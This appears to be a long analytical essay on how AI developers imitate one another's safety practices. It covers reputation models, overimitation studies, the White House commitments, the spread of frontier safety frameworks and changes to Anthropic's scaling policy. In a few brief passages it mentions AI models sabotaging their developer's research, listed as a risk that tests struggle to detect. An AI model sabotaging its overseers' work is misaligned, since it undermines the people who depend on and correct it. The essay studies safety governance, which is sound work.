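Speed is the easiest payoff to observe because release dates are public. If a developer skips a month of testing, everyone can see the earlier release but not the added risk. Revenue is harder to observe and harder still to connect with a safety practice. For models that anyone can download, researchers can at least compare downloads before and after a developer adds a model card.

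Reputation could reward safety if customers learned which products were safe. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, criticise existing race models for neglecting users' trust and the effects of public scandals. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, by Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, partly fills this gap with a model in which developers copy others that earn more. Users in the model can pay for reports on which developers are safe, rely on free but worthless reports, or ignore reports.

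Safe developers earn more in this model when

g(2q − 1)b > c

where g is the share of users who follow the good reports, q is the chance that a report is correct, b is what a developer earns from a user who adopts its product, and c is the extra cost of making the product safe. If q is 0.9, b is 0.4 and c is 0.1, more than 31 per cent of users must follow the good reports. If q falls to 0.6, safety doesn't pay even if everyone follows them.

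When most products are safe, users stop paying for reports and trust every product, so unsafe developers return until the reports become worth buying again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found that 38.6 per cent of the starting conditions they tried led instead to a state in which every developer was unsafe and no user adopted anything. This state was permanent unless people occasionally changed strategy at random, in which case simulations showed that the population could escape.

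The model covers harm to the user, such as bad medical advice, but not harm to society. A customer who gets good answers from a chatbot has little personal reason to stop using it because it might help a stranger make a weapon. Protecting against the most severe risks should therefore improve a developer's reputation only if customers, recruits or investors care about other people.

Legal liability can make developers pay for the harm they cause others, which restores the difference in payoffs that disappears when everyone shares the damage. For imitators, the frequency of penalties matters as well as their size. Suppose each of the six risk-takers has a 10 per cent chance each year of a fine of 30. The average cost to each is 3 a year, enough to make caution more profitable, and the chance that at least one company is fined within three years is 85 per cent. A 1 per cent chance of a fine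 of 300 has the same average cost, but the chance that any company is fined in that time is only 17 per cent. Imitators should therefore learn more reliably from frequent small penalties than from rare large ones.

Direct tests can also show a safeguard's benefit before an accident. FAR.AI's red-teaming exercise, for example, let developers see whose defences had held and whose had broken. Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better safeguard at comparable or lower cost depends on such comparisons. These tests work best for safeguards that outsiders can attack, and much less well for internal security or for protection against a model that sabotages its developer's research.

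## Adoption in substance and adoption in form

A developer can copy only part of a competitor's safety practice. Adoption in substance changes spending, procedures or release decisions, while adoption in form changes only the name, the document or the visible ritual. Any of the three transmission biases can spread either kind, so the number of adopters does not measure how much developers have changed their conduct.

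### Four things a developer can copy

The wording of a safety norm is the easiest part to copy. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that biologists will try to get weapons advice out of every new model before release. A competitor can add the same promise to its own framework within days, and anyone can detect the copying by comparing the two texts.

The procedure is what staff do to keep the promise. Dated records would show whether biologists tested the finished model and whether managers had the results before they approved the release. A test report published after the launch is not enough to establish either point, but an outside tester who took part may be able to confirm the dates.

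Resources are the people, money, computing power and authority behind the procedure. One company may give the job to a single biologist for two days and another to twenty biologists for two months. The difference would show in budgets and staff numbers, and in whether the company shortens the testing period when a launch is running late.

Testing affects decisions if the developer releases a model later, to fewer people or with stronger safeguards than it otherwise would have. The best evidence is a release plan that was made before the tests and changed after the results. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a likely case. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help somebody make biological weapons. The account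 comes from the companies themselves, but it describes what they did with particular models.

A developer can adopt some safety practices without others. A small company may test its models carefully but never publish a policy, and a large one may pay for an excellent safety team but ignore its advice.

### Two developers with the same policy

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, have identical policies and have each released five models. Alder once delayed a release for two months after a bad test result, while Birch has never delayed one. This difference doesn't show that only Alder takes its policy seriously, because Birch may never have had a bad test result.

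Five releases without a delay are too few to tell whether Birch follows its policy. Suppose the policy, honestly applied, would require a delay for one release in ten, and that a developer that ignored it would never delay. A developer that always followed the policy would still have a 59 per cent chance of making five releases without a delay. An observer who initially thought Birch was equally likely to follow or ignore its policy should put the chance that it follows the policy at 37 per cent after five releases without a delay, and at 11 per cent after twenty.

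Birch may also have found its problems earlier. If its staff noticed a dangerous ability during training and dealt with it before Birch set a release date, the policy changed what Birch did without causing a delay that outsiders could see. Alder's delay shows that its policy mattered once, but not that Alder would accept the same delay with a competitor about to launch.

A better test is what each company did when a result crossed a threshold in its policy. If Birch got such a result and released the model on schedule with no extra safeguards, it has adopted the policy only in form. If Birch never got such a result, nobody knows yet whether it has adopted the policy in substance. An auditor with access to the test results could tell these cases apart, which can't be done by reading the two policies alone.

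### Copying without knowing which steps matter

Developers can adopt a practice in form without intending to deceive. This can happen when the practice is causally opaque, meaning that a learner can see the steps but not which of them produce the result. A young hunter who copies an expert's charm along with his bows cannot tell which of them makes the expert successful. Similarly, a developer who sees that a competitor with a long safety framework has had no serious accident cannot tell whether the framework is the reason.

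Psychologists call the copying of useless steps overimitation. Whiten, Allan and colleagues studied it among visitors to Edinburgh Zoo who did not know they were in an experiment (*Social Learning in the Real-World*, 2016). A researcher posing as a visitor removed a bolt from a transparent puzzle box and banged a stick against its false ceiling, which visibly achieved nothing, then opened a door and took out a reward. Of 100 people who watched her and then got the reward themselves, 84 copied some or all of the pointless steps. Only 18 of the 121 who had not watched her performed any of them. Adults copied the steps about as much as children did.

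Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans drop steps they recognise as irrelevant, according to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*. Humans may keep such steps for social reasons. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, 62 per cent of children copied a needless action at least once, and these children rated the action as more irrational than the other children did. Similarly, a developer's lawyers might keep a clause because other frameworks have it, even though they consider it useless.

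Even a developer that overimitates, copying more than it needs to, might adopt a norm only in form. The zoo visitors could see every step, but outsiders to an AI company see mainly its documents. A developer that sincerely copied everything it could see might therefore end up with the headings and the committees, but not the staff time and internal arguments that made them work.

A developer that copies a step without the reason for it may also struggle when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues more generally that people who copy a technique without the reason for it succeed as long as the situation stays the same. For example, a developer might copy a test of whether a chatbot gives novices useful advice about weapons. Once the developer's models can operate laboratory equipment, that test may miss the main danger, and staff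 who know what the test was for are more likely to notice.

*Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* describes an experiment in which players of a fishing game left messages for later players. In a stable setting, most messages said which bait to use. In a changing setting, players shifted towards saying which fish to aim for, which stayed useful when the right bait changed. Many still recommended bait, however, and only the groups in the stable setting improved over six generations. Because AI changes fast, developers would benefit from copying one another's aims, but the experiment gives some reason to expect that they will often copy procedures instead.

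People can sometimes improve a practice they barely understand if they get quick feedback. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated a study in which chains of five people tried to make a weighted wheel roll faster down a track, with each person seeing some of the previous person's attempts. By the fourth person, the wheels came close to the maximum speed. The original researchers took this as evidence that a technology can improve without anyone understanding it. Högberg and colleagues object that the experiment records only what people did, so it cannot show that they weren't reasoning about causes. Either way, the players saw a time after each attempt, while a developer may wait years for comparable feedback on a policy meant to prevent catastrophes.

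Passing on an explanation along with the practice does not always help. In *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) gave participants theories about a system, some accurate and some misleading. Both kinds led participants to consider fewer alternatives. The first safety frameworks may have had a similar effect on later ones by focusing developers on dangers that already had thresholds.

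### Copying how a decision is made

Westphal, Seidel and Stewart (2001), in *Second-Order Imitation*, distinguish copying a decision from copying the process behind it. They studied large American companies whose directors also sat on other companies' boards. If a company shared a director with a firm in another industry that imitated its competitors' business strategy, the company tended to imitate its own competitors' strategy, acquisitions and executive pay. In one of their illustrations, a drug company may copy a cosmetics company's practice of setting its research budget by looking at what competitors spend, though it has no reason to match the cosmetics company's budget.

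Westphal and colleagues argue that a process can pass between companies more easily than a policy because it suits more situations. Directors also take part in the decisions, and people tend to remember the steps they went through better than the outcome.

An AI developer copying the decision might adopt a competitor's danger threshold. To copy the process, it would learn how the competitor chose that threshold and use the same method. If the competitor had asked weapons experts which steps defeat most attackers, for example, the developer would ask its own experts. It might end up with a different threshold and a framework that looked nothing like the original, so similar wording is a poor measure of how much one company has learned from another.

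The process a developer copies may involve little thought. In Westphal and colleagues' study, the process that spread was imitation itself. If a developer learned from others to write its safety policy by checking what competitors had written, it would have copied a process but might still adopt everything in form only.

Most of the board ties in that study linked companies in different industries, which leaves open how a process would spread between competitors. Some evidence suggests that it spreads poorly. *High-Fidelity Social Learning* reports a field experiment in which a Chilean charity hired 400 workers to estimate how likely its fundraisers were to win over pedestrians. Workers then saw other people's average estimates. They were 17 percentage points more likely to move towards an estimate if it came from people at their own college than if the message named no institution, and most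 of that difference came from workers who replaced their own estimate entirely. A college's prestige made no significant difference. The paper also cites a study of 36 pizza shops in which know-how spread between shops with the same owner but not between shops with different owners. Both settings are very different from AI model testing, but a testing method probably spreads more easily between two teams at one developer than between two developers.

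### Practices that seem to work

A practice can also last because people believe in it. People tend to keep practices that seem to serve their goals, which Singh, in *Subjective selection and the evolution of complex culture*, calls subjective selection. Over time this makes a practice more convincing, but more effective only if people can tell what works. Singh applies the idea to technology and institutions as well as to magic. Singh (2025), in *Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold*, adds that societies develop similar traditions because people everywhere want similar things, such as to heal illness and explain misfortune. This is another way developers could arrive at similar frameworks without copying one another.

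Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, tested whether an attractive but wasteful solution can survive even when learners copy successful people. Their 480 participants fed nine virtual plants with blue, yellow and red nutrients, which cost 2, 6 and 10 units. The colours made no difference to the harvest, so the best solution was one blue nutrient per plant, for a total of 18 units. Participants worked in chains of four generations. Each new participant saw the scores and advice of three predecessors and could choose one to learn from.

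The average score rose by about 17 points per generation when all the plants were grey, but did not improve significantly when they were coloured. Many participants matched nutrients to plants by colour, for example by mixing blue and red for a purple plant. This cost about five times as much as the best solution. Learners in both groups relied on scores about equally, choosing the top scorer 72 per cent of the time with grey plants and 78 per cent with coloured ones. Payoff-biased copying failed with the coloured plants because participants tried too few alternatives for learners to choose from.

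Luck made the waste harder to notice, because it could change the harvest from nine plants by as much as 360 points, while colour matching wasted only about 72. But luck affected grey plants in the same way, so it cannot explain the difference between the groups. Saral and colleagues note that results outside the laboratory are often noisier and slower to arrive, which could make people rely even more on what appeals to them.

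Safety policies have attractive features. Anthropic modelled its numbered AI safety levels on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The resemblance may be useful, since both schemes match precautions to danger. It may also make the AI levels seem better established than they are, because biosafety rules draw on long experience with known germs.

### Does form outrun substance?

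There is a general reason to expect documents to spread faster than the conduct they describe. Changing conduct is harder than publishing a document, and outsiders can see a developer's documents but little of what it does or what results. Customers, recruits and officials can reward only what they see, so a developer that wants their approval can get most of it by publishing.

Outsiders can see some conduct, though. Red-teamers such as those at FAR.AI can attack a released model, and former employees sometimes speak out. If the argument is right, the gap between form and substance should be narrowest for defences against jailbreaks and widest for internal security.

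Following a safety norm in practice usually takes more money and effort than writing a document about it, but how much more varies widely. Security against theft partly pays for itself, because it protects a company's most valuable property as well as the public. Classifiers like Anthropic's are much less of a burden to a company than a long delay to a release.

Results are also hard to observe in medicine. *The Agential View of Misfortune* points out that many patients recover despite a bad treatment and some die despite a good one, so finding out what works usually takes controlled experiments with large samples. Such experiments are impossible with a dozen developers and a catastrophe that has not happened. Results are easier to observe for defences that researchers can test directly, and researchers can also measure how quickly a company fixes a reported fault.

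Whether audiences reward a policy that exists only on paper depends partly on the risk of exposure. Suppose, on a single scale of value, a developer loses 1 by publishing a policy and gains 10 in goodwill, then loses another 6 by carrying it out and gains nothing more. A developer that cares only about goodwill will publish the policy but not carry it out. If it would lose 40 by being exposed as a hypocrite, it does better to carry out the policy once the chance of exposure passes 15 per cent. But if the goodwill is worth only 5, that same risk makes it best to publish nothing, so closer scrutiny can also discourage developers from publishing policies.

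The argument also rests on the assumption that the document comes before the practice. A developer may have tested its models for years before anybody wrote the procedure down, in which case publication reveals a practice that already existed. Determining which came first requires the dates of both.

### When a document begins to bind

A policy that a company publishes for show can still change the company's conduct later. The company may hire people to carry it out, and they can quote it to a manager who wants to skip a test. Critics can hold the company to its own words, which are harder for it to dismiss than someone else's standards. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a statement written for public relations can also become a legal duty, with penalties for breaking it.

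Some evidence suggests that critics can use published information in this way. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, cite a study of an index that scores technology and telecommunications companies on their respect for users' rights. The study drew on internal documents and interviews with company representatives and campaigners, and concluded that the index had given social movements information they could use. This finding does not show that the companies changed.

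A company can also rewrite its policy, as four leading developers did with their pledges to pause. A law that makes companies keep their promises may even encourage them to rewrite those promises in vaguer terms, which are harder to violate. Published commitments will probably constrain companies most where the law also sets a minimum, or where employees and critics object to weakening a promise as strongly as to breaking it.

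### Hospitals, chemical plants and surgical checklists

*Customization or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) examined how more than 2,700 American hospitals adopted total quality management, a method of measuring work and continually improving it. Early adopters tended to fit the method to their own problems, while later ones were more likely to adopt the standard version, which brought them legitimacy but smaller efficiency gains.

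The hospitals are the clearest precedent for the idea that late adopters copy the form. If AI developers behave like them, near-identical frameworks from late adopters deserve some suspicion. However, a standard form is more useful in AI safety than in hospital management, because outsiders need to compare different developers' test results.

The chemical industry offers a closer parallel to voluntary safety commitments. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, American chemical manufacturers set up a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow shared codes on safety and pollution, but at first they faced no outside audits or penalties. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions*, compared toxic emissions from members' and non-members' plants between 1987 and 1996 and found that members improved more slowly.

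That result is evidence against the hope that a shared promise and the desire for peers' approval will be enough. It does not prove that the programme slowed any company down, since companies that join may differ from those that stay out. AI developers are fewer and attract more attention than chemical companies, so peer pressure might work better on them, but they have no equivalent of the public register of chemical emissions.

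Surgical checklists show how much can depend on how an organisation adopts a practice. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals around the world. Surgical teams had to stop at set moments to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and major complications from 11 to 7 per cent.

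Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, which required them to report publicly how often they used a checklist. The hospitals reported using it for nearly every operation. Yet the death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, and neither change was statistically significant.

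One explanation is that the Ontario teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations the list was meant to prompt. But Ontario's death rate was already less than half that of the eight hospitals, which left less room for improvement. Its figures are also compatible with a real fall in deaths of up to a fifth. The eight hospitals had no comparison group, so something other than the checklist may have helped them. The two studies are consistent with a gap between form and substance but don't prove one. They show that near-perfect reported compliance can occur with little measurable benefit.

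### Did companies keep their White House commitments?

The nearest equivalent for AI concerns eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House, including on red-teaming, security and public reporting. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple in July 2024. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments and no system for monitoring them.

Wang and colleagues broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence of each in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the scores, and the whole team then settled the rest. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 per cent.

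Companies did best on items that required little of them. All 16 had joined a forum for sharing information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models, while five reported safety evaluations. Scores for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a model, averaged 17 per cent in the abstract and 23 per cent in the detailed results.

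This pattern fits the argument that norms are adopted more in form than in substance, but a zero means only that the researchers found insufficient public evidence. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. A point does not prove adoption in substance either. Meta earned one for protecting children through partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

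Early signatories scored much higher than later ones. The last column of the table leaves out the four items on watermarking and tracing AI-generated images and sound, because companies that made no models for generating them received those points automatically.

| Signed | Companies | Average score | Without watermarking items |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% | 64.3% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% | 36.5% |
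| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13.3% | 15.4% |

A two-month difference in time can hardly explain the gap between the first two groups, since both had more than 15 months before the scoring ended. Apple had only about five months, so its low score is harder to interpret.

The later signatories might have been imitators that wanted to appear on the same list as the leaders. The study did not examine why companies signed, so it has no direct evidence of this. The dates may also reflect when the White House approached each company rather than how keen it was to sign.

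The later signatories may have lacked safety specialists rather than money. Apple and Nvidia are among the richest companies in the world, yet Nvidia scored 50 per cent and Apple 13, while Anthropic, a far smaller company, scored 80. This makes lack of money an unconvincing explanation for low scores, but a rich company may still have few people who work on AI safety. Six of the seven July signatories documented red-teaming by their own staff, compared with one of the eight that signed in September. For red-teaming by outsiders, the figures were four of seven and four of eight. Internal red-teaming requires a company to have its own specialists, whereas it can bring in outsiders for a single exercise.

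Many of the later signatories were also less involved in developing AI models. Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir are mainly software companies, and Wang and colleagues question whether firms that largely do not develop models should be asked to protect model weights. They hypothesize that the commitments better matched what the first group already did. That seems more likely than imitation, and it would mean that some of the high scores reflect practices that predate the commitments.

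Of the seven companies that signed in July 2023, only Inflection, a start-up, did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024, making it the one case that separates early signing from forum membership. The other six took the six highest scores, while Inflection scored 37 per cent, below the September average. This suggests that signing early was not enough by itself, but Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, leaving the company few people to keep its promises. Forum membership also raised scores directly, since it was the main way to earn a point for sharing information about risks.

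Scores for the same companies from before July 2023 would help separate these explanations. If the leaders already did most of what they promised, their high scores are weak evidence about the effect of signing. If a well-funded later signatory with its own advanced models added only the items that outsiders could see, imitation would become much more plausible.

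## How responsible scaling policies spread and what was adopted

Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy in September 2023, two months after it and six other companies made the first White House commitments. The policy went further than those commitments by naming model abilities that would require the company to strengthen its safeguards or stop. By March 2025, eleven other companies had published frameworks. Most did so close to a deadline they had all accepted, so the wording of the frameworks is better evidence of who copied whom than the dates are. The best evidence that developers adopted the frameworks in substance is what they did when a promise became hard to keep.

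### From one framework to twelve

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic says both followed its own policy "within a few months". This is accurate for OpenAI's framework, which came three months later, but generous for Google DeepMind's, which came eight months later.

A few days after Google DeepMind's announcement, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit and promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies, according to METR. In these frameworks, companies had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain how they would stay below them, and promise not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't.

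| Period | New frameworks | Total |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | 2 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 3 |
| Mid-2024 | Magic, Naver | 5 |
| Early 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft), Nvidia | 12 |
| April to December 2025 | None | 12 |

Magic is an American start-up that builds coding models, Naver is a South Korean internet company, and G42 is a technology group in the United Arab Emirates. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, and its December list contained the same twelve names. The total was still twelve when Williams and Freund analysed Anthropic's new policy in early 2026.

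All twelve companies had signed the Seoul commitments, at the summit or later. METR lists six of the other eight signatories as having published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Z.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published one for AI that runs on its own devices.

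In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found safety frameworks at five of the nine developers it assessed. Mistral and the three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, still had none. The Chinese companies had signed separate safety commitments from a research institute under China's industry ministry. The commitments cover testing models, looking for security weaknesses and assessing how people might misuse advanced systems, but one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers dismissed such pledges as "generic". Chinese developers may therefore share a norm of their own that they can meet without publishing a framework.

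### Laws and the White House accord

California's Senate Bill 53 became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act followed in December. Illinois has similar legislation. All three define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must describe how they set thresholds for dangerous abilities and what they do when a model reaches one. The California and New York requirements apply to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to Lawfare.

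In California, a developer that breaks its own safety framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a large AI company. Stelling, Murray and colleagues point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. Developers can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. Mistral has signed the code, so it may have given the office a framework without publishing it.

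The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Amodei says the accord also encouraged companies to take steps similar to Anthropic's earlier promise to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have.

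### What the dates can explain

The Seoul deadline fits the record better than any transmission bias does. It explains the rush to publish frameworks in early 2025, the absence of frameworks from companies that had not signed, and the halt after the date passed. The match between signing and publishing is a little misleading, though, because companies willing to publish a framework were also more likely to sign. The deadline also doesn't explain why companies signed.

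Prestige bias is most plausible for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the first two companies to follow Anthropic. If they admired Anthropic's safety work, each could have followed as soon as it had a draft ready. The officials who drafted the Seoul commitments could draw on published frameworks, so the commitments may then have spread Anthropic's influence to companies that had no special regard for it. A company that signed to please those officials was not showing prestige bias towards Anthropic, even if its framework included some of Anthropic's ideas.

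Conformity cannot explain the growth from three frameworks to twelve. Three adopters are 15 per cent of the twenty eventual signatories, and conformist copying of moderate strength (D = 0.5 in Boyd and Richerson's model) would have cut that share to an expected 10.5 per cent in one round. Once twelve had published, conformity should have favoured adoption, but only weakly, because twelve is close to half of twenty. The same model predicts a gain of only half a company per round at that point, so the lack of new adopters is hardly evidence against conformity.

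Payoff bias could explain why companies published frameworks in early 2025 only if they had seen earlier adopters benefit from theirs. Such a benefit is hard to identify. Anthropic was growing quickly, but so were competitors with thinner policies, and customers were buying models for their capabilities.

The laws came too late to cause the first twelve frameworks, although companies may have expected them. California's governor vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in September 2024, and a company that foresaw another attempt had a reason to publish its own version. Legal compulsion better explains what companies wrote later. Anthropic first published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, just before California's law took effect. It describes large-scale harm almost exactly as the law does, as more than fifty deaths in a single incident or $1 billion of damage.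 OpenAI's framework, which is older than the law, refers instead to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The companies also influenced legislators. Anthropic says the early frameworks helped shape the Californian, New York and European rules, as do Williams and Freund. A company that wrote its first framework in 2026 could therefore be obeying a law shaped by a competitor's voluntary policy without having read that policy.

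### Shared headings and shared wording

METR identifies nine elements that recur in the frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the use of released models | 12 |
| Arrangements for accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
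| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

All twelve companies included the elements that leave them the most freedom, such as a promise to update the policy. A condition for halting development could make a company fall behind its competitors. Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI left out such conditions, even though the Seoul commitments they had signed called for them.

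The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain all nine elements, as expected, since METR based its original analysis on those three. The nine later adopters together have 62 of a possible 81 elements, or 77 per cent. Among them, Meta, G42 and Microsoft also have all nine, while Cohere has only four.

Some of the policies' wording hints at copying. Microsoft grades dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI's first framework did. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, but both companies may have borrowed the scale from computer-security specialists, who have long graded software flaws this way. Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" closely resembles Google DeepMind's earlier "Critical Capability Levels". Anthropic's threshold for help with weapons refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds", and OpenAI's 2025 framework refers to anyone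 with "a basic relevant technical background".

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also both used a doubling in the pace of progress to measure the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework gave the example of progress at twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. Anthropic's threshold is a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Researchers at both companies know the same literature and could have arrived at this measure separately.

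If these were borrowed, they came from three different companies. Other developers do not seem to have adopted Anthropic's label, "AI Safety Level". This is not what we would expect if they had all copied a single prestigious leader, quirks included.

Some of the resemblance probably comes from outside advisers. METR offers example drafts to developers considering a framework, and SaferAI, the nonprofit whose researchers carried out Stelling and colleagues' study, helped G42 write its policy.

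### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on every criterion, giving phrases such as "we may consider" lower marks than firm promises. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

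Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33, G42 at 24, Meta at 21 and Google DeepMind at 20. Cohere had the lowest at 8, and the median was 18. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is a reason for caution about G42's rank, though the researchers disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score.

Late adopters copied the headings more fully than the detail. The other nine companies' frameworks contain 77 per cent as many of METR's elements as those of the first three, but score only 54 per cent as high in Stelling and colleagues' grading, averaging about 16 per cent against 29. The comparison is rough, because METR records whether an element is present, while Stelling and colleagues grade how well a company describes it. The averages also hide a good deal of variation, since G42 and Meta, both late adopters, scored higher than Google DeepMind,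 one of the first three.

Any developer could have matched Anthropic's score of 34 per cent by copying its framework word for word. Only OpenAI came close, scoring higher than Anthropic on identifying and analysing risks but lower on governance. Companies evidently did not copy the whole document. They seem to have taken the general design and then written most of the promises themselves or left them out.

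### Failure to adopt and failure to invent

A developer that adopted the best version of each commitment found among the twelve would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues calculate this "peer ceiling" by combining the highest score on each criterion, using the usual weights.

| Area | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
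| Treating risks | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Analysing risks | 39% | 17% | 22 |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the wide gap in governance exists because most companies have not adopted good practices that are already in use. G42 has a formal committee of managers responsible for AI risk, while nine of the twelve companies score zero on that criterion. OpenAI has an advisory group that reviews test results and safeguards, Anthropic lets staff report violations anonymously, and Nvidia promises regular safety drills. Seven companies score zero for internal audit of AI risks. Three of them, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, have auditors for their finances, so they are presumably familiar with the idea.

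Even the highest scores for analysing risks were low, which looks more like a failure to invent methods than a failure to copy them. No company scored above 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept in terms outsiders could check, so companies had little to copy from one another. Research would help much more here than any kind of copying.

The two explanations are harder to tell apart when a company drops something it once had. OpenAI's first framework set up a dedicated team effort to find new categories of risk, but its current one does not. Nine of the twelve frameworks score zero on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk, which might suggest that nobody knows how to do it, although OpenAI once had a practice for it.

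The peer ceiling also depends on how scattered the good practices are. Suppose three developers each score 90 on a different one of three criteria and zero on the other two. Each averages 30, but the ceiling is 90. A high ceiling means that at least one company has promised each practice, though a single company might not be able to do them all at once. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Smaller developers may have useful lessons for the leaders, or they may find ambitious promises easy to make because their models are unlikely to reach the thresholds soon.

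A more serious limit is that the study scores documents rather than conduct. A company with careful staff and a short policy will look worse than one with a long policy that nobody follows. The study also checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A developer could score well for a clear threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

Stelling and colleagues also recorded how two frameworks changed during the study. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised that outsiders would test its safeguards, but in the August version it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. The draft also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the final version omitted them.

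In the third version of its policy, from September 2025, Google DeepMind no longer promised to update its safety arguments and said only that it might do so if necessary. It also merged two thresholds for cyberattacks into one and dropped the example of a doubling in the speed of AI research. Neither company gave a clear justification. If a developer doesn't explain why it changed a policy, outsiders cannot tell whether it has learned something or is backsliding.

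### What Anthropic's policy forced, and what it gave up

Anthropic hoped that its policy would be "an internal forcing function" that would make staff treat important safeguards as conditions for launching a model. Anthropic says this worked for its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, which it developed to comply with the policy's third safety level. These safeguards count as adoption in substance because the company built them, they affect what users can get from its models, and outsiders can test them by trying to break them.

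It is less certain that Anthropic's policy caused it to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened theirs in similar circumstances, under differently worded frameworks. All three companies may have acted on worrying test results, whatever their policies required. The best evidence for Anthropic's account would be internal records showing that a manager wanted to launch without the classifiers but gave way because of the policy.

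Version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. It also dropped Anthropic's earlier description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The new version turned a demanding level of security, meant to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights, into a recommendation for the whole industry, and it specified safeguards for only the next level of ability. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks and added sabotage by AI models.

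Anthropic was concerned about falling behind less careful competitors, and it had also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish.

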